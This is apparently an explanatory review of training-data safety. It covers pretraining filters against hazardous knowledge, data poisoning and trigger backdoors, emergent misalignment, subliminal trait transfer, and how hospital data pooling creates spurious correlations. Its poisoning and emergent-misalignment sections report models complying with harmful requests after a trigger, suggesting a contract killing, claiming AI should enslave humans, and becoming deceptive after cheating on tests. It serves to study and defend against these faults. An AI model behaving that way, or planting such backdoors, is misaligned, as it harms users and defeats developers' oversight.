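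The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of closely related biology. They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens needed to activate only one feature weakly, so that the whole of a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be labelled as medical. Running this on the full training set would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a sample of the labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the context.

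They then tried two ways of filtering. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and it replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power actually used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the largest models slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects.

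A model without medical knowledge must still recognise a medical question to decline it. After some refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports a different pattern. It left hazardous sentences in the training text and put a special marker in front of them. Models that retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject refused more precisely. The findings probably differ because the tasks differ. A model can tell medicine from cookery simply because one of them is unfamiliar, but it needs to know some virology to tell a dangerous question about viruses from a harmless one. Rathi and Radford's results support this, since their filtered models were poor at telling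 text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels on purpose, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, which removes more tokens, both dangerous and harmless, and this loss harms larger models less. But Rathi and Radford worry that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, about four times the size of their largest model.

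### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic filtered text about actual weapons, with weaker results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. They report that this cut harmful knowledge by 33%. The actual scores on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and because guessing gives 25%, the calculation is

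(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which was small to begin with. Scores for science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude to write harmful and harmless examples and tested several classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harm, did best but would have cost too much to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model did nearly as well. The team then added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, expecting this to improve the filter, but a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. Real web pages probably differ from the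 invented examples Sonnet was tested on, so a developer who tests a filter only on invented documents can easily overrate it.

### Confining or suppressing the knowledge

If nobody can label all the dangerous text correctly, a developer can try to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as dangerous updated only that part, and text confidently labelled as safe trained the rest with that part switched off. Unlabelled text could update the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

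The method's advantage is in handling unlabelled dangerous text. Once the reserved part of the model begins to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates that part too, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from both labelled and unlabelled text. The team first tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. When some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, ordinary filtering quickly stopped working, while the new method lost its effect more slowly.

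They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For a given loss of biology, the model kept more general knowledge than a filtered model did, although training was about 6% less efficient. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning. It took the same amount after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, but only 13 million after RMU, a common unlearning method.

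*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, has its own removable module. A developer could run the complete model for vetted scientists and remove the virology module for everyone else. Doing the same by filtering would require training a separate model for each group of users. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. With both methods, the restricted model fell further behind the complete one in the removed subjects as model size increased. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would resist an attacker with much more data.

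The removed text can also serve as a negative example. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of their models' training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

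| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filter | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filter with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone but did somewhat more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain that model. The figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies use different models and subjects and define recovery differently, so their token counts are hard to compare.

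### Models trained on proteins and DNA

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. Scientists use these models to predict how proteins and genes behave, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

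Maiwald's team tested this by training versions of another protein model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the data and others on data with some or all of the viral proteins removed. Removing all the viral proteins made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of these proteins, and it also made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

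Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The team measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered data but by only 0.071 with filtered data. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with either dataset. However, most of the average loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, on which the unfiltered model had been especially good.

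Further training on the excluded proteins also reversed the protection. It restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most protein sequences are public, so an attacker doesn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien's team is counting on. Filtering should protect better where the removed data is hard to find, which is one reason to also restrict access to the most sensitive data.

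Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured prediction, which is some way from the ability to cause harm.

### From these experiments to frontier models

The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers trained it only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. In several of the studies, filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this gap widens because unfiltered models improve faster. A filtered model may still get better at the dangerous subject as it grows. A developer who wants to know whether a novice could follow a filtered model's advice should look at the model's absolute performance rather than the gap.

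Larger models may also be better at inferring what a filter removed, as the tiny model did by combining harmless facts about invented drugs. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also cite a study of gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective and another in which it failed for niche scientific topics. They suspect success depends on the details of the filter, which companies seldom publish.

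A multiple-choice exam checks whether a model can recall or recognise a fact, but building a weapon also takes planning, practical skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A low score is therefore reassuring only if missing facts are holding the attacker back and nobody can supply them in the prompt.

The harm to legitimate science is hard to judge from the same tests. Shilov and colleagues report a precision of 44% for the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not hazardous. Scores for general knowledge held up, but a vaccine researcher may need the advanced virology that is closest to the dangerous material. A narrow filter would keep most of that virology but might leave enough for the model to work out what was removed. A filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model much less useful to people who fight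 disease.

The case for filtering is weaker still when a model can search the web, because it can fetch the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search engine could find the same page without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a model can also explain a difficult paper and combine it with others. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring programs more to detect. That helps a company that runs its own model, but not when an attacker runs the model on their own computer, where nobody is monitoring it.

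Filtering is most useful to developers who publish their weights, because they lose nearly every other safeguard on release. A company that keeps its weights private has other defences, and it could reasonably decide that broad filtering would harm science more than it would improve safety.

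## How can a small amount of bad data do large harm?

A small amount of bad data can do disproportionate harm. Since 2025, researchers have found that a few hundred documents can introduce a fault in a model, however much clean text surrounds them, and that a few thousand faulty examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They have also found that some data makes a model less safe even though a reader would find nothing wrong with it. These findings are exceptions to the usual assumption of developers who filter training data, which is that harm is roughly proportional to the share of bad text, so removing most of that text should prevent most of the harm. Toxic web pages fit this assumption somewhat, since stricter filters produced steadily less toxic models.

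### A few hundred poisoned documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The attacker would then have to plant billions of tokens in a dataset of several trillion, so the largest models seemed fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

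The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the most from a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and ran every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

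The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team counted the backdoor as working if the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

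The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Yet the attack worked about equally well on both, probably because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the model doesn't learn from clean text that anything different should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution.

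The same pattern appeared in continued training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, which learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also appeared in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These are simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

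False facts probably work differently from a backdoor, because they have to compete with correct text on the same subject. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when they made misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. That is about six times the share of poison in Souly's largest model. The harm may depend on misinformation's share of the text about a particular drug or disease, which can be high even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny.

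### What a random check would find

Suppose a pretraining dataset contains a billion documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and a team reads 100,000 documents chosen at random. The chance that the team sees at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5%. To raise the chance to 95%, the team would have to read about 12 million documents. At one minute each, that would take 100 people roughly a year of full-time work. They would also have to recognise the poisoned document when they saw it.

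A program can check every document, but most of the documents it flags may be clean. Suppose a detector finds all 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of about a billion and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about a million documents, and only one in 4,000 of them would be poisoned. Discarding them all would still be sensible, since the dataset would lose only 0.1% of its text. However, this works only if the detector can recognise poison, and routine quality filters are designed to detect other things.

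Random checks are much more useful for the smaller datasets used in post-training. If 250 of 100,000 examples are bad, a person who reads 1,000 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

### Bad examples that change behaviour elsewhere

In fine-tuning, bad examples can also do harm without any trigger. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested a contract killing to a user who complained about their husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans.

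On selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Other researchers got rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues ran several controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The team therefore suspects that the apparent intention behind an answer matters as well as its content. An assistant that hides a security flaw in someone's program is behaving maliciously, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. The misaligned models mostly still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of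 refusals alone could miss the problem.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault becomes misaligned more generally. It also reports that a model can learn the narrow fault alone, but that the general one is a more stable and efficient solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied between test questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict how well it would answer each question afterwards.

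In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. Subtle mistakes, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The team then used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

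On this account, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes it imitate villains more, because doing so makes bad advice more likely, and it takes on the rest of their behaviour too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million pretraining documents for text connected with similar features in four open models. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Removing such stories might help, but the search doesn't establish this.

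Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data causes misalignment by mixing correct and incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for programming answers it appeared only when 75% contained insecure code. Even 25% is a large share of a dataset, so a few stray errors in fine-tuning data probably won't turn a model malicious. However, 1,500 wrong health answers are a tiny fraction of all the data the model has trained on, and they affected its behaviour far beyond health.

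Broad misalignment from bad data is clearest when the data is artificial. Fine-tuning on wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

Good data can reverse the damage quickly. When the OpenAI team trained the insecure-code model on between 120 and 200 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to reduce a fault's spread to other behavior more than they reduce the fault itself.

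### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The fine-tuned model was misaligned, especially when the test questions looked like the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, so an alert reviewer might have noticed a problem. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

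*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer containing anything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is then sometimes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

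Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. The argument is easiest to follow for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Suppose the base model has parameters *θ* and the teacher has *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student starts at *θ* and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its parameters change by *ηJᵀJδ*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

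*δ* · (*ηJᵀJδ*) = *η*|*Jδ*|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher as a whole, including its fondness for cats. For a student with a different starting point, *J* is different and the argument doesn't hold. It also covers only one small step, so it can't predict how much of the trait will pass.

A content filter misses the trait because no single example contains it. The signal is a slight shift in which numbers the teacher chooses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. The paper also notes that backdoors can transfer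 this way.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

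In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all 160 million parameters of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also found transfer between models that didn't share a starting point. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the typical gain over a matched control in those cases.

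| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. In Pythia, the random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, which supports the idea that the trait can pass through number frequencies alone. In larger models from the Olmo family, they produced only 5% to 36%.

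Most of this work concerns favourite animals in fairly small models, so it doesn't show that a dangerous trait would spread through a company's products. But developers often train new models on text generated by earlier ones, and the two sometimes share a base model. Removing objectionable text would not rule out the effect.

### Ordinary instructions that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contains neither errors nor a hidden trait. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but it had shifted towards compliance in general, apparently because the models had trained on thousands of helpful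 answers and no refusals.

DataShield tries to find the examples that contribute most to this shift. The team first recorded the model's internal activity for 100 harmful requests, each with both a compliant answer and a refusal. The average difference gives a "compliance direction", *v*. Each training example then receives the score

(*h*(training answer) − *h*(model's own answer)) · *v*,

where *h* is the average internal activity over an answer. To save computing power, the team estimated the second term from the activity at the end of the request. A high score means that the example pushes the model towards compliance.

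In one experiment, the team took 10,000 examples from each collection and dropped the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in one of the three tests.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% |
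| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

Dropping the examples helped in every case, but only Llama 3 with Alpaca came close to its original safety. With Dolly, both Llama models still answered about half or more of the harmful requests. The damage seems to come from many examples that each contribute a little, so removing a fifth of them can't fully undo it.

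Judging examples by their content worked much less well. The team used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to choose the 1,000 safest examples from Dolly. After training on them, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 66.75% of the time, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random examples and 2% after training on the 1,000 that DataShield rated safest. The same data also had very different effects on different models, so a developer can't safely rely on another developer's test of a dataset.

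### Which defences have evidence

Further training on clean data weakens some faults, but not reliably. It quickly reversed emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments and slowly eroded the backdoor in Souly's German-switching experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), however, researchers poisoned the pretraining data of three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoors survived post-training on clean demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning tasks. Souly and colleagues had left open whether backdoors would survive such post-training. The evidence so far is discouraging, though it covers only small models.

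Ordinary tests of the finished model are a weak defence, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. The medical misinformation in Alber's study didn't lower scores on standard language benchmarks either. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing medical models specifically for misinformation and checking their answers against biomedical databases. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them, and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. This method works where experts have already recorded the facts, but it wouldn't detect a backdoor that makes a model write bad code.

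Looking inside a model may give earlier warning than testing its behaviour. In OpenAI's mixture experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the behavioural tests still found no misalignment. However, the researchers knew what kind of fault they were looking for, and they could compare the model before and after a short round of fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither advantage.

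Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest or have an unusual effect on the model. Some evidence supports its use in fine-tuning, where DataShield, a version of this method, partly succeeded, as described above. Souly and colleagues did not test outlier detection against poisoned pretraining data. They also cite an attack in which a model learns a response that never appears in its training text, so searching the text for that response would find nothing.

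The case for provenance checks and for limits on how much text any one source can contribute rests on reasoning, as no published experiment seems to have tested them directly against these attacks. A limit of 100 documents per website would have kept a single poisoned site below the number that worked in Souly's main experiment, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled several sites. Trusted sources can be poisoned too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of the Dolma dataset. For text written by language models, the record should include which model wrote it and that model's base, since subliminal transfer is much stronger between models that share a base.

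## Does combining data from many sources make models more reliable?

Pooling data from many sources limits the damage that any one poisoned source can do, but most organisations do it to get examples of situations they have seldom recorded themselves. Good data for this purpose covers enough situations and has correct labels. Most experiments on pooling come from workplace safety, medicine and image recognition, where researchers can train one model on an organisation's own records and another on the pooled records, then test both on the same cases.

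### Accident records from nine companies

The most direct test of pooling data for safety uses workplace injury records. Tixier and Hallowell (2023), in *Safer Together*, combined 57,262 accident reports from nine large companies in construction, oil and gas, and electricity transmission and delivery. A program reduced each report to a list of conditions that someone could have observed before the accident. If a worker tripped on a cable while carrying timber to a truck, the list would be "cable", "object on the floor", "lumber" and "light vehicle". The models used these lists to predict the severity and type of injury, the body part affected, the type of accident, and the kind of energy that caused the injury, such as gravity or heat.

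The researchers made 50 comparisons, each for one company, industry and outcome. A model that used the pooled data beat the company's own model in 41 of them (82%). They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. In those 41 comparisons, the average gain was 4.4 points out of 100 and the largest was 15.3. Pooled models also predicted about two more categories of outcome on average, since one company may have too few burns or fractures for a model to learn from.

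The 82% figure probably overstates the benefit of pooling. Each comparison used the best pooled score and the best company-specific score, and the researchers had up to ten pooled versions to choose from but only three company-specific ones. When they averaged the results over companies, only 48 of the 150 scores for pooled versions beat the company-specific score. Some of the winning versions also combined the pooled model with the company's own. The table shows the best pooled version's lead over the company-specific models, in F1 points.

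| Outcome | Construction | Electricity | Oil and gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | −3.5 | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Body part | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
| Type of injury | +3.5 | +10.0 | +3.1 |
| Type of accident | −5.8 | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| Energy source | +4.5 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Pooling data did not improve predictions of severity in two of the three industries, and severity is arguably what a safety manager most wants to know.

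Models trained on data pooled within one industry had a better top score than those trained on all the data in 9 of the table's 15 cells, but in only 5 of the 11 where pooling helped. Tixier and Hallowell also combined pooled models with a company's own by adding their predictions together with adjustable weights. This often worked better than the pooled model alone, raising scores by an average of 3.9 points for severity and 6.2 for type of injury, but it didn't help with body part or energy source. The best weight for the pooled model varied widely, while the best weight for the company's own model was nearly always close to the maximum, which suggests that a company's own records remain valuable after it joins a pool.

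Both researchers work for the research arm of SafetyAI, the body that collects and standardises these records, so they have an interest in the pool's success. They argue that pooling would give useful predictions to small companies with few or no records, but they tested the models only on companies whose records were in the pool. Pooling improved predictions for one of three outcomes at the smallest contributor, which had 1,965 accidents, and for all five at the next smallest, which had 2,225.

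### Adding a second hospital

Pooling looks riskier in medicine. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated four public collections of chest X-rays as four hospitals. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, they trained one model on one hospital's X-rays and another on those plus a second hospital's, then tested both on patients from the two hospitals. Pairing each hospital with the other three in turn, across nine labels, gave 108 settings.

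They compared the models by worst-group accuracy. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of the two hospitals, and recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. A model can have high average accuracy and still miss most of the sick patients at one hospital, especially if the disease is rare there.

Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. The test favored pooling, because half of the groups came from that hospital. When the team kept the total number of X-rays the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so part of the benefit of pooling came from having more images.

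Most of these models were poor to begin with. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare can also make a model less likely to diagnose it at any hospital. A developer could partly correct this by lowering the cut-off for a diagnosis. The 43% figure therefore does not estimate how often pooling would harm a carefully adjusted medical product.

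Still, a pooled model can be worse than a local one, at least for some patients. This result undermines the common assumption that the fully pooled model is the upper limit on performance. *Exploring the limits of localization*, a study of federated learning across a national network of hospitals, makes this assumption, for example.

### How pooling creates a false clue

Compton and colleagues blame most of the harm on a spurious correlation that appears only in the combined data. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest scans, and B's scanner prints a small letter in the corner of every image.

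| | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A (no letter) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hospital B (letter) | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Pool | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |

Within either hospital, the letter is useless, because every scan has it or none does. But across the pool, a scan with the letter is five times as likely to show disease. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks patients by the letter alone, breaking ties at random. The chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, known as the AUC, is

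(5/6 × 9/14) + ½ × (5/6 × 5/14 + 1/6 × 9/14) ≈ 0.74.

The first term is the chance that the sick patient comes from B and the healthy one from A. The second term covers pairs from the same hospital, which the model ranks correctly half the time. Within each hospital, the model's AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, even though the overall AUC of 0.74 looks like moderate skill.

A real model would use the lungs as well as the letter. Suppose the lungs show a faint shadow that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. At hospital A, the shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. At B, it raises them from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If the model diagnoses disease when the probability is above 50%, it will miss every sick patient at A whose only sign is this shadow.

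The 25% and 75% are correct as long as the disease rates don't change. But if an outbreak raised the rate at A to 50%, the correct figure there would also be 75%, and the model would still predict 25%. If a third hospital bought the same scanner as B but had a disease rate of 10%, the model would greatly overestimate the risk for its patients. A model that can score well by using the letter may also learn the subtler signs of disease less well.

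Real hospitals can differ by more than this. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, the share of patients with partly collapsed lung tissue ranged from 1.7% at one centre to 27.6% at another. Removing visible letters wouldn't solve the problem either, because the whole image carries traces of its origin. Compton and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two pairs of hospitals an X-ray came from. It was right 99.6% of the time using an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the middle of the image.

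The errors of the pooled models fit this explanation. A model that relies on which hospital a patient came from should become more accurate for sick patients at hospitals where the disease is common and for healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and less accurate for everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 settings where pooling lowered worst-group accuracy.

Some early research on COVID-19 had an extreme version of the problem, because the X-rays of sick and healthy patients came from different sources. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published studies took their non-COVID-19 X-rays from a collection of images of children aged one to five. A model could then do well by distinguishing children from adults. Removing such an obvious difference may not be enough. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional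 Neural Networks*, the researchers removed large age differences and several other clues, but their models still used signs of where the images came from to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

### Hospitals outside the pool

A false clue, such as which hospital an X-ray came from, can make a pooled model look better in testing. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes models trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On a mixed test set from both, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.931, but sorting the same patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. The table shows results for each hospital separately and for a third in Indiana that contributed no training data.

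| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Pooling made almost no difference within NIH and Mount Sinai, so most of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. At Indiana, the pooled model did better than either single-hospital model, which is the study's best evidence for pooling. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the margins of error overlap.

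To isolate the effect of disease rates, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test set. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other raised the score on the pooled test set but not in Indiana, so a developer who tested only on pooled data would have chosen the wrong model.

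Other medical studies have found small effects in either direction. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on intensive-care patients from two Dutch hospitals performed as well at each hospital as that hospital's own model. At a third hospital, it scored 71.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing, compared with 69.7 and 70.5 for the two single-hospital models. Training on the third hospital's own data helped more than pooling, giving a score of 76.5. *ActiTect*, on a tool that screens for a sleep disorder using movement sensors, reports that the multi-centre model ranked patients about as well as the single-centre one but was slightly less accurate for yes-or-no results.

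### Balancing the pool

A developer can remove the false clue by making the disease equally common in both hospitals' data. In the worked example, this means discarding 800 of A's 900 healthy scans, which leaves A with 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. The letter then no longer predicts disease, but the pool has shrunk from 2,000 scans to 1,200.

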